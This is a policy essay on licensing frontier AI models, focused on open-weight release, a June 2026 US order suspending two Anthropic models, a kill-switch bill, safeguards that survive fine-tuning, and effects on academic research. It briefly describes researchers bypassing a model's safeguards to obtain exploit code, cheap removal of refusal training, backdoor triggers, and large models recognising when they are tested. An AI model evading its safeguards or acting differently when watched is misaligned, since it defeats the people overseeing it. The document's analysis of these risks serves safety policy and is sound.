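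Hosted and downloadable models differ most in how well their developers can monitor use. When Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026, it required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days to find and study attempts to get round the safeguards. The publisher of a downloadable model cannot see what people do with their own copies, and some users choose open models for that reason. The publisher could ask hosting companies to monitor their customers and could search public sites for versions with the safeguards removed, but this would be expensive for a small developer and would miss all private use.

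An open developer can check identities by asking for a name and an institution before each download. Toh and Jain would accept such gated downloads for some models below the frontier. But the check covers only the first recipient, who can pass the file to anyone. If the developer forbids sharing and vets every applicant, the model is no longer open-weight in the usual sense.

Anderljung and colleagues wanted a licence to train to require security against theft. An open developer can meet this condition in full until it releases the weights, after which there is nothing left to steal. Meeting it costs an open developer about as much as it costs a closed company, which is difficult but not impossible for a university. The drafting matters because a duty to keep the weights confidential would implicitly ban open release, while a duty to prevent *unauthorised* access would still let the developer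 publish them.

The last of the usual conditions makes developers responsible for derivative models. Closed developers have this problem too, since some let customers fine-tune a model on the company's servers, and Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed a closed model's protections that way. But a closed developer can notice and cancel the customer's access, while an open developer may never learn that a derivative exists. An open developer can have its own staff try to remove the safeguards before release, as OpenAI did with its gpt-oss models in 2025, so a duty to test for foreseeable changes is costly but feasible. It cannot prevent every harmful change, however, and unlimited liability for those changes could deter it as effectively as a duty to prevent them.

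### The order of 12 June 2026

The US government imposed a licence requirement on two closed models in June 2026, and the episode shows how much the usual licence conditions depend on a model being hosted. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the requirement as the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

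Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about both models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving access to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The department treated use of the hosted service as an export, although it had long advised companies that remote access to software was not one.

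Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig explains that such checks are hard even with more time because customers build a model into their own tools and automated agents, which send it requests on behalf of people Anthropic has never dealt with.

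A closed developer, then, could not meet the identity condition either, but it could obey the order by taking a more drastic step that the publisher of a downloadable model cannot take.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several less capable models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but four members of Congress, from both parties, raised a similar question on 18 June. Their *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) asked the department whether unrestricted open-weight models had the same capability.

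The government relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June, it let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, stating in a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) that "a license will no longer be required" for them. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers. It blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also stopped more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also promised to tell officials about malicious use, to keep watching for security problems and to contribute to standards for later models (The Next Web, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

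If Anthropic had instead published Fable 5's weights on 9 June, many people would have had copies by 12 June. Assuming export law applies to published material, the department could have made Anthropic delete the file and stop its own service. It could also have sent letters to American hosting companies, which would have had some effect because few people own the hardware to run a frontier model. But one legal ground for the order was the risk that foreign military-intelligence services would use the models, and those services can afford their own hardware.

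The later steps would have achieved even less. Approved organisations would never have lost access, so readmitting them would have been pointless. The new classifier works alongside the model, so it would have protected only the copies whose owners chose to run it. Fable 5's training to refuse dangerous requests would have been part of the weights, but people can remove such training cheaply. Since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model, publishing Fable 5's weights would have come close to giving everyone Mythos 5, without any need for the Amazon researchers' technique.

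However, if one expects governments to misuse a power to withdraw models, their inability to withdraw open ones is an advantage. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government was recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over one narrow weakness. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that some observers saw the order as a further attempt by the administration to punish the company. If the models had been downloadable, people with copies could have kept using them through the 18-day suspension.

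### Who has to hold the switch

The following month, US Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). It would require covered companies to maintain the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off users and shut the model down, but it would not require a licence. If a serious incident occurred, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order companies to use these controls, and companies that disobeyed could be fined up to $20 million a day. The bill was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the end of the session.

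How the duty applies to downloaded copies depends on the definition of a covered company. The company must operate the system, offer it to others through "a programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism", and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The system must have taken more than $100 million of computing to develop. The duty would generally fall on whoever can shut the system down. A developer that only publishes weights would seem to fall outside the definition, since it neither operates nor hosts the system for others. A cloud company that earned enough from hosting the same weights would be covered, even though it had not trained the model.

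The difficult case is a large company that both publishes a model's weights and sells access to a hosted version. The company would have to be able to "shut down such technology", but the bill does not specify whether that includes copies on other people's computers. If it does, the company could not comply. The requirement more plausibly covers only copies the company hosts, because the bill also refers to suspending accounts and slowing the rate at which a system runs, which only a host can do. Lieu also seems to have had hosted models in mind, since he justified the bill in an interview by pointing to hacks by "advanced closed-weight models" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Adding a sentence that limits the duty to copies under the company's control would remove the ambiguity.

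These definitions could change, since the department would have 90 days to update them by rule and would then revisit them every year, considering factors including "the manner in which the model weights" are available. Officials could cite that factor to exempt open developers, because they have no switch, or to cover them, because their models are the hardest to stop. The rules could not override the bill's exemption for anyone who operates a system or offers it to others solely for personal, academic or non-commercial use. That exemption would protect a university's research service, but it might not protect a university that published weights under a licence allowing commercial use if the department had extended the definition to publishers.

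### A decision that nobody can reverse

If a regulator drops the conditions that open developers cannot meet, its only remaining control is the decision whether to approve the release. Officials can suspend approval of a closed model when something goes wrong, but approval of an open release is final. A refusal can be revisited, since the developer can apply again the next year. Even a regulator with no prejudice against open models therefore has reason to demand stronger evidence for them than it does for closed ones.

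An invented example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a harmless model would bring benefits worth 1 unit a month for 24 months, and a dangerous one would do net damage of 49 units a month. If the model is closed, officials notice the danger after a month and stop it. If it is open, the damage continues for the full 24 months. With *p* as the probability that the model is dangerous, the expected value of approval is:

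Closed: 24 × (1 − *p*) − 49 × *p*

Open: 24 × (1 − *p*) − 49 × 24 × *p*

Approving the closed model is worthwhile if *p* is below about 33%, but approving the open one is worthwhile only if *p* is below 2%. At any probability in between, a regulator applying the same standard to the same test results would approve the closed model and refuse the open one.

Real cases are less clear-cut. Officials might take much longer than a month to notice a problem, and a closed model can do irreversible harm within a month. Open release may also bring larger benefits, and damage counts against a model only if people could not have done it with existing tools. These points narrow the gap between open and closed models, but some gap remains unless the ability to stop a model has no value.

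Testing is unlikely to reduce the probability to 2% for a very capable model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. In the same month, Anthropic acknowledged that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced state programmes to develop weapons of mass destruction. It had released the model anyway. After inconclusive tests, a closed developer can still monitor the model's use and withdraw it if necessary, but an open developer has no comparable safeguards to offer.

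Concern for their own reputations also gives officials a reason to refuse licences. Everyone will know who approved a model that causes a disaster, but nobody can point to the discoveries that people would have made with a refused one. That pressure exists for closed models too, but it is stronger for open ones because officials cannot correct a mistaken approval after release. This is perhaps the best argument that licensing would foreclose open release at the frontier, because it doesn't depend on a badly drafted condition or a hostile regulator.

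### Narrower duties and earlier tests

Defenders of licensing can answer that a law can limit shutdown, monitoring and identity-check duties to copies under the developer's control, as the final version of California's SB 1047 did for shutdown. Duties limited in this way would not by themselves make open release unlawful, but they would not cover copies outside the developer's control. If a regulator thinks a model is safe only while someone can turn it off, narrowing the shutdown duty gives the regulator no reason to approve publication.

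A stronger reply is to do the work before release, when the open developer still has full control. Anthropic in effect proposed this in July 2026 when it called for mandatory testing. Tests of an open-weight model have to include modifying it. Toh and Jain call resistance to hostile fine-tuning the test that matters for any open release. Testers would attack the model with a stated amount of data and computing, then measure what the altered version could do. This partly answers Toh and Jain's objection to testing only the original model, though testers can't try methods that nobody has invented yet.

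A regulator could also approve a release in stages. The developer would first offer the model as a hosted service, perhaps to a limited group, and publish the weights some months later if no serious problems had emerged. Closed developers already release models gradually. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners on the day the government partly restored Mythos 5. A staged open release would provide some evidence from actual use before the weights were published, but a small developer would have to pay for hosting, and months of supervised use would not show what people could do after altering the weights.

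### Safeguards that survive a download

An open model would be much easier to approve if it could keep its safeguards after people altered it. Developers usually add safeguards after the main training run, by teaching the model to refuse certain requests. The model still has the underlying knowledge, so a little further training can bring it out again. Researchers have had more success keeping the knowledge out of the model from the start.

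O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text with documents related to dangerous biology removed. A list of keywords flagged suspect documents, and in one version a small classifier then checked some of them. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. The filtered models did much worse on questions about the removed material and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted efforts to teach them the material with 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training could withstand.

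That attack is still small in absolute terms. By the formula for training compute, it takes about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a thousandth of what the model took to train, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that an attacker could easily afford to continue. They expect good training text to be harder to get than compute, since the public, fairly harmless dataset and tests they used cost their creators over $200,000.

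Their filtered models could also use dangerous information when someone supplied it with the question, for example through a search tool. Adding another safeguard after training helped, but no combination they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied information. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accordingly ranks filtering among the most durable defences for open models but advises developers not to rely on it alone. That advice is harder for open developers to follow because several of the other usual defences, such as monitoring, exist only on a hosted service.

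Actively suppressing knowledge during training may make it even harder to restore. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, did this in a one-billion-parameter model, using medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous material. To match an unfiltered model, an attacker needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning text as after filtering alone.

Filtering has a commercial drawback because it also removes abilities that legitimate customers want. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that could avoid this. The researchers, from AE Studio and Anthropic among others, added small modules to a model and steered what it learned about each sensitive subject mainly into that subject's module. Deleting a module removes most of the model's knowledge of that subject. A developer could therefore train one model, offer the complete version to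 vetted customers on a hosted service, and publish the weights with the sensitive modules deleted. In the experiments, deleting modules worked about as well as training a separate filtered model for each combination of subjects, and for five combinations it took a fifth of the computation.

The modular method also coped better with imperfect labels, which matters because nobody can label the whole internet correctly. When the researchers labelled only half the training data, a conventionally filtered model did as well on the excluded subjects as an ordinary model 85% of the way through training. A model trained with the modular method did as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through, which is a clear improvement but means it still knew a good deal about those subjects.

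Roland and colleagues tested models of up to 5 billion parameters, and they don't know whether the results hold for frontier models or after the further training that turns a raw model into a product. Their simulated attackers also had only about half a million tokens of text, one six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used. Roland and colleagues expect attackers with substantially more text to recover part of the missing ability.

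All these methods work best when the dangerous knowledge is separate from the useful knowledge. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as unresolved whether filtering can limit harmful abilities that overlap closely with beneficial ones, such as attacking and defending computer systems. Roland and colleagues included cybersecurity, but the data they isolated came from research papers, and a model can learn a great deal about breaking software by learning to write it. The existing evidence therefore offers more hope for open models that lack dangerous knowledge of biology than for open models that are very good at programming but poor at hacking, the ability that led to the June order.

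Developers must also build in these safeguards before or during the main training run. If a regulator demanded them only when a developer applied to publish, the developer would have to retrain the model, which a large company might be able to afford but a university almost certainly could not. An open developer could plan for this condition only if the regulator announced well in advance which subjects the model must not cover and how large an attack it must withstand.

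## How a licence would reach university research

Academics study AI models in three main ways. Some train a model from scratch, many fine-tune models that others have released or examine their internals, and some query a closed model through its hosted service. A licence would mainly bind those who train models.

*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) classified about 6,500 papers from 2022 to 2024 on foundation models, which are large general-purpose models adaptable to many tasks. Academics led about three-quarters of the papers. Only 13.3% of the papers dealt with pre-training, the main run that produces a model, while 36.1% dealt with adapting a trained model and 48.7% with running one. Any harm from licensing to academic research would therefore probably be mostly indirect.

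### What a university can afford to train

A typical academic can use about four GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions and found that they could usually use one to eight GPUs for days at a time, or weeks if they were better equipped. Most (85%) had no budget for renting more from a cloud company. Only 17% did any pre-training, and their models had under a billion parameters.

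The survey was small, and Khandelwal and colleagues recruited partly by word of mouth, but larger studies found similar results. The median accepted paper in Hao and colleagues' collection used four GPUs. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) examined 13,921 papers from leading language-processing conferences. Among the 2025 papers that gave a GPU count, 11.7% used nine or more. Papers can understate the total, though. When Hao and colleagues compared 140 papers with what the first authors told them, 46% of the authors had used more GPUs than their papers reported.

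Such a laboratory would fall far short of the usual thresholds even if its computing power had been greatly understated. The median setup in Chen and colleagues' 2025 papers could perform at most 1,248 trillion operations a second, about as many as four of Nvidia's A100 chips. Running continuously at that speed, it would need about 250 years to reach 10^25 FLOP and 2,500 years to reach 10^26.

Much lower thresholds could cover university research. The same setup would take about three months to reach 10^22 FLOP, the level at which regulation would begin under the strictest of the international proposals in *How to Catch a GPU*. It would need two and a half years to reach 10^23, the 2023 executive order's threshold for biological models, but a biology group with ten times the equipment could get there in three months.

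Public programmes give academics access to bigger machines. Allen and Taufer (2026) report in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* that the pilot of the US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for a centre to run the resource. A month earlier it had started a $100 million programme that will initially support ten regional computing hubs, according to *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure* (Bennet, 2026).

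An equal split would give each hub $10 million, enough at Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices for one run of 10^25 FLOP if the hub served no other researchers. Public machines serve many projects, so each project stays small. Cost had already shut universities out of frontier development before anyone needed a licence. Allen and Taufer cite a count by the research group Epoch AI, which found no notable AI model from academia in 2024.

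### Universities that pool their machines

The exceptions are institutions that concentrate public or charitable money on a single model. At the price Heim and Koessler assumed, the computing for the main training run of Apertus, the Swiss public model, would have cost about $4 million, and the computing for Ai2's Olmo 3 32B would have cost under $1 million. Staff, experiments and failed runs would add a good deal to both. Apertus used about a sixteenth of 10^26 FLOP and Olmo 3 about a hundredth.

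*Position: If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger public effort, OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of 20 European institutions with more than 10 million GPU-hours on four public supercomputers. At the peak speed of an A100 chip, that would come to about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Real training runs are well below peak speed, but some of the European machines have faster chips, so the whole allocation is roughly at the European threshold. If licensing began at that level, the consortium would need a licence only for a model that used nearly all of its allocation, and so far it has released many small models.

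Tan and colleagues complain that European countries divided their public computing among so many national language models that no project had enough for a frontier model. They want governments to pool resources and use public money to sustain work that includes fully open projects such as Olmo and the newer Marin. Following this advice would move university-led models towards the licensing threshold. James Landay of Stanford goes further, arguing in Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026) that universities should build leading-edge systems themselves. A licensing requirement would apply to those systems, but to almost nothing that universities train now.

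A consortium would also find some licence conditions harder to meet than a company would. It is harder to decide who should hold the licence and answer for breaches when 20 institutions share the work and other bodies own the computers. Preventing theft is harder on a supercomputer with hundreds of unrelated users. If a licence restricted foreign nationals' access, as the June 2026 order against Anthropic did, it could exclude many of a university's doctoral students from their own project.

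### Research on models that others release

In Hao and colleagues' collection, researchers used Meta's open-weight Llama models more than any others. If regulators refused to let companies publish the weights of capable models, or companies stopped applying for licences, academics would lose access to future models even if the law exempted every university.

Some research does require access to a model's weights. Interpretability researchers record a model's internal activity while it processes text, look for patterns that correspond to a concept or behaviour, and change those patterns to see whether the output changes. A hosted service usually returns only the output. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* lists interpretability and some alignment research among the work that needs direct access to a model's parameters.

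Experiments are also easier to replicate with downloaded weights, because the file stays the same, whereas a company can change or retire a hosted model between experiments. Repeating the training, however, also requires the data and code.

It is less clear how much of this work needs *frontier* weights, which most laboratories could not load. Stanford HAI gives the size of Kimi K3 as 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, the file would be 1,400 gigabytes. Four 80-gigabyte A100s hold 320 gigabytes, and a laboratory would need 18 of these chips just to store the model. Researchers can rent time on a bigger machine, but few have the budget.

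Most models that fit on academic hardware would fall below a compute threshold. Llama 3.1 8B had about 6 million downloads a month in early 2026, according to Tan and colleagues. Meta trained it on roughly 15 trillion tokens, which comes to about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a tenth of the European threshold of 10^25. A licensing law with the same threshold would not have covered its release. A capability threshold might cover small models if they became good enough at something dangerous.

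Researchers have also used small models for some of the work most relevant to licensing, including experiments by O'Brien, Glarou, Roland and their colleagues on safeguards that still work after a model is downloaded. None of the models in those experiments had more than 7 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the results hold for frontier models. Researchers can develop a method on a small model, but someone eventually has to test it on a large one.

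Chen and colleagues' citation counts suggest that influential work does not usually depend on a lot of hardware. From 2020 to 2023, the best-equipped fifth of papers accounted for at least 84% of the reported computing capability but no more than 32% of the citations. A tenfold increase in capability went with a rise of only 3.5 percentage points in a paper's citation rank. This is indirect evidence at best. It covers one field and leaves out most papers because they did not report their hardware fully. It also measures GPUs rather than access to weights, so a student counted as having only two GPUs may have written a much-cited paper about a model that cost Meta millions.

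Landay argues that open weights alone do not let researchers study how training data shapes a model's cultural assumptions or how fairly it represents different populations. Olmo, which is far below the threshold, is more useful than Kimi K3 for those questions because its training data is published.

The loss from licensing would grow with time. Researchers studying how a model stores facts could use copies of today's open models for years. But those studying how the newest models plan, deceive their testers or find software flaws would soon be working with outdated models.

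Academic research on released models depends heavily on what a few companies find worth giving away, so this supply is not secure even without licensing. Tan and colleagues cite a report that Llama 4 will be the last of its family, as Meta turns towards closed models. Fully open alternatives exist, but Olmo 3 7B had about 170,000 monthly downloads when Llama 3.1 8B had 6 million.

### Research through a hosted service

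Academics who study closed models already work under the companies' rules. Tan and colleagues explain that companies may monitor researchers' use or cut off their access, and that researchers often cannot confirm which version of a model they are testing or whether it behaves the same way for ordinary customers. OpenAI's terms forbid using its models' outputs to develop competing ones, which can rule out some distillation experiments.

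Licence conditions that require companies to monitor customers and block suspicious ones would probably make this harder, because a researcher who tests whether safeguards work sends the same kinds of requests as an attacker. Companies could run a programme for vetted researchers, but they would decide who qualifies, and a critic of the company might worry about asking. When a government suspends a closed model, research on it also stops, as must have happened with Fable 5 in June 2026.

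Licensing could also improve access for independent researchers. A company that doesn't need a licence can decline their requests, but a regulator that can refuse a licence could make access a condition of granting it. Tan and colleagues propose something similar for publicly funded models, whose developers would have to admit auditors and keep old versions available.

Access of this kind could extend to a model's internals. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a US research service, hosts open-weight models on shared machines and lets researchers remotely run experiments on the models' internal activity. Researchers can therefore do interpretability work without having the weights themselves, as long as someone who has them is willing to host the model. A closed developer could offer the same tools for its own model, but outsiders might use them to learn trade secrets or get around the safeguards,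 and few companies would accept that risk unless a regulator insisted.

### Small stand-ins for large models

Another proposal, *Position: Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025), would have companies publish a small "analog" of each frontier model. Each analog would have between 0.5% and 5% of the original's parameters and a similar design. The company would train it on the same data, distil the large model's abilities into it, and publish its weights under a permissive open-source licence within one to three months of the large model's release.

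This is a duty to publish, and it doesn't require developers to get permission to release the large model. A government could still combine it with licensing by refusing to allow a large model's open release while requiring an open analog. The analogs would be a convenient size for academics. An analog of a model as big as Kimi K3 would have between 14 and 140 billion parameters, and even the largest would fit on four A100s at two bytes per parameter.

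Upadhyay and colleagues, who work at the company Martian, estimate the cost at about $93,000 for an analog with 8 billion parameters. That looks low, because their budget allows 5,700 GPU-hours for the main training run, enough for such a model to process fewer than half a trillion tokens even on H100 chips at full speed. The rule requires the same data as the large model, which can be 15 trillion tokens or more. Training on all of it would cost about $500,000 at Heim and Koessler's price, which a frontier developer could still easily afford.

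It is harder to know whether findings from a small model apply to a large one. Upadhyay and colleagues rely mainly on experiments with steering vectors, which are patterns added to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. In one experiment, researchers gave models a backdoor, so that a trigger set off harmful behaviour. They found a steering vector that suppressed this behaviour in a model with half a billion parameters, then translated the vector for models with 1.5 and 3 billion. The trigger had worked nearly every time in the larger models, but with the translated vector it worked less than 5% of the time. Another group moved steering vectors from models of 1 or 3 billion parameters into one of 8 billion with similar success.

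These results are encouraging, but Kimi K3 is 350 times the size of the largest model in those tests. Upadhyay and colleagues concede that some behaviours may appear only at frontier scale and that research on transfer is young. If a large model learns to recognise when it is being tested and its analog does not, studying the analog will not reveal the problem. Landay wants universities to study leading-edge systems and "not proxy models". Analogs would be a useful supplement to frontier access. They would substitute for it much better in research on general mechanisms than in research on what the newest models can do.

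The proposal could also conflict with a capability threshold. Distillation works well enough that an analog with 140 billion parameters might be dangerous, and the government would then be requiring a company to publish a model that another part of the law forbids it to release. Upadhyay and colleagues would have the company carry out a security evaluation first, but this might lead it to remove the abilities that safety researchers most want to examine.

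### What happened to research on dangerous pathogens

Nobody has measured what frontier licensing does to academics, since no such system has operated for long. The closest precedent with measured effects is the US system for regulating dangerous pathogens and toxins, which Morse (2015) reviews in *Pathogen Security*. The system began after a man with ties to a white supremacist group ordered plague bacteria by post in 1995, which no law forbade. At first, only laboratories that shipped or received the listed agents had to register. After the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people, Congress extended the rules to laboratories that possessed the agents. These laboratories had to register and accept inspections, and the government checked the background of everyone with access.

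In a 2010 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Dias and colleagues studied the effects by comparing American research on anthrax and Ebola before and after 2002. They counted papers, authors and collaborations between institutions, and used research on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the rules did not cover, as a control. They also matched the papers to funding records and interviewed scientists. The table gives the average number of papers per million dollars of funding, as Morse reports them.

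| Organism | Under the rules? | Before 2002 | After 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | Yes | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | Yes | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (control) | No | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Research on the control organism also became more expensive, so the rules cannot explain the whole increase. Relative to the control, the cost of research rose by a factor of about 3.7 for anthrax and 1.5 for Ebola. Morse, who worked at the federal agency that helps to run the system, thinks other causes may explain part of even this increase, such as the price of laboratory animals and of work in high-containment laboratories. Much of the new money may also have gone to different and more expensive kinds of research.

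The scientists themselves said the rules slowed them down. In *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, Grant reports that some told Dias and colleagues that paperwork doubled the time their work took, and that research money went on cameras, guards and walls. A virologist at an Army laboratory, which had extra rules of its own, said that new staff once waited about a month for access to its most secure area, but by 2010 waited six to nine months to enter even the less secure laboratory where they trained.

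Yet the number of papers a year rose markedly, more institutions took part, and new scientists arrived, though many soon left. Collaboration with foreign scientists fell for anthrax but not for Ebola. In a later survey that Morse cites, 93.4% of investigators agreed that the government should regulate these agents. This does not look like foreclosure, but the government was greatly increasing biodefence funding at the time. Had funding stayed level, a fall from 17 papers per million dollars to 3 would have meant a collapse in anthrax research. Academic AI laboratories that had to absorb similar costs could not count on a similar increase in funding.

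Part of the burden came from poor design. Until 2010 the same controls applied to every listed agent, although some were far more dangerous than others. An executive order then required officials to identify the most dangerous, and they chose 13 for stricter security. Germany, by contrast, added no new biosecurity law after 2001. Since 1900 it had required scientists who work with dangerous pathogens to meet educational requirements and hold a state licence. Research continued under that system, though we can't tell from this how much the licences burdened researchers.

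The most important difference from AI licensing is that an approved pathogen laboratory gets the pathogen. By the end of 2012, more than 13,000 people at over 400 facilities had permission to work with listed agents. If a regulator refused to let a company publish a model's weights, no outside researcher would get them, however trustworthy. A law could copy the pathogen system by letting registered universities hold weights that the public may not download. Interpretability research and much replication could then continue, though at a higher cost. But a thief can put a model's weights online within hours, whereas someone who steals a vial of anthrax still needs the skill to grow and spread it, so a regulator might demand security that only a handful of universities could provide.

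## Costs, foreign models and whether only closed companies would remain

Some critics of licensing predict that start-ups, non-profits and universities would drop out, leaving only companies with closed models. That would happen only if a licence cost more than open developers can pay or had terms they cannot meet, and if open models from other countries also became unavailable.

### Fixed costs and small budgets

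An applicant for a licence would have to pay for safety tests, outside audits, lawyers and staff to deal with the regulator. Most of these costs depend little on the size of the training budget. Testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen requires much the same experts for a model that cost $5 million to train as for one that cost $1 billion, although a bigger model costs more to run during the tests.

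Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* estimates that $60 million a year would fund the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's model-testing body, well enough to evaluate models regularly. If CAISI recovered the whole sum from applicants and 15 models a year needed a licence, each applicant would owe roughly $4 million. Fifteen is the middle of Kumar and Manning's forecast for a threshold at a tenth of the largest training run.

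| Training budget | Approximate compute at 2024 prices | $4 million as a share of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 7 × 10^24 FLOP | 80% |
| $100 million | 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP | 4% |
| $1 billion | 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP | 0.4% |

The actual cost could be lower, since CAISI would spend some of the money on other work, or higher, since applicants would also need their own lawyers, security and compliance staff. Whatever the cost, it would be 200 times as large a share of the smallest of these budgets as of the largest.

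If a licence cost $4 million, the objection to its cost would be strong at the European compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP and fairly weak at the American threshold of 10^26. At the prices Heim and Koessler assumed, the smallest developer covered at 10^25 would have spent about $7 million on computing, and the licence would add 57%. At 10^26, it would have spent about $70 million, and the licence would add just under 6%. A developer with only $5 million to spend, which would presumably give up if it had to buy a licence, would not need one under either threshold, because $5 million buys less than 10^25 FLOP. The objection gets stronger as computing gets cheaper, and if prices halved, the smallest developer above 10^25 would pay more for the licence than for the computing.

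Capability thresholds offer no such protection, because they can cover very cheap models. At Heim and Koessler's rental price, the Stanford-led group's fine-tuning run on 16 chips cost less than $15. If a similar run produced a model that needed a licence, no university group would pay $4 million to publish it.

A government could avoid much of this by paying for the tests itself, as the US and British governments did for Kimi K3. Their testers published a joint assessment of the model's hacking abilities on 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot launched it and four days before the weights came out. The assessment covered only one kind of risk, but it suggests that testing need not take months.

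Deciding what to do with the results can take longer. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, written by a former head of AI diplomacy at the State Department, reports that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the findings then sat inside the Commerce Department for months because its leaders could not decide what to do.

Public money would not make up for that kind of delay. Moonshot released Kimi K3 about six months after Kimi K2.5, so an open model held back half a year for licensing could be out of date before anyone downloaded it. A closed developer would lose sales during the same delay, but it would usually have an older model to sell.

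### Who pays for a free model

A closed developer can recover the cost of a licence by charging its users slightly more, but the publisher of a free model may have no one to charge. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, on servers in the United States, to help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Airbnb has paid Alibaba nothing for the models, and the delivery company DoorDash has paid nothing to the developers of the 25 families of Chinese models it has deployed.

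Some publishers of open weights make money from them indirectly. Nvidia gives models away partly because people who build on them buy more of its chips (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). Moonshot sells access to a hosted version of Kimi K3, and its terms require companies with annual revenue above $20 million to negotiate a separate agreement if they sell access to the model. Other Chinese developers have backers willing to cover losses. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, found that the leading ones were losing a lot of money and relied on state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing.

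According to the guest commentary in AI Frontiers, if progress keeps depending on scale, only firms with other lucrative businesses may be willing to give frontier models away, and perhaps only for a time. Market pressure may therefore already be pushing small open developers out of the frontier, and a licence would add to it. Non-profits are the most exposed. Ai2 has no chip business to support its Olmo models, so money it spent on compliance would come out of its research.

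Few of the developers that now release the most capable open weights are small. They include Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) in China; Nvidia, Amazon and Google in the United States; and Mistral in France. Reflection AI, an American start-up, released its first open-weight model, Beam, in October 2026. Zhou reports that Nvidia had invested about $800 million in the company, so a $4 million licence would cost 0.5 per cent of that investment.

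Reflection might not need a licence. Beam uses 23 billion of its 501 billion parameters at a time, so its main training run would have needed about 72 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, more than twice as many as Kimi K2.5 was trained on.

Most of these developers could afford to apply. Refusal, and conditions that no publisher of weights can meet, threaten them more than the cost of applying. Lower fees would help a non-profit whose model crossed the threshold, but would do very little for the companies that publish the strongest open models.

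### Developers beyond the licence's reach

A US licence would bind developers in the United States. Moonshot, a Beijing company, could publish its next model without a licence, and Americans could download it unless another law stopped them. A licence that applied only to developers could therefore drive American companies out of open frontier models while leaving foreign ones available in the United States.

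The suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 gave foreign developers a smaller opportunity of this kind. Zhipu launched its open-weight model GLM-5.2 the day after Fable 5 went offline and cited the order as proof that customers could not rely on American models. The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights* reports that Zhipu's shares rose by 33%. The episode shows how a foreign rival can exploit American restrictions. It is weaker evidence that licensing would make open developers emigrate, because Fable 5 was a closed model.

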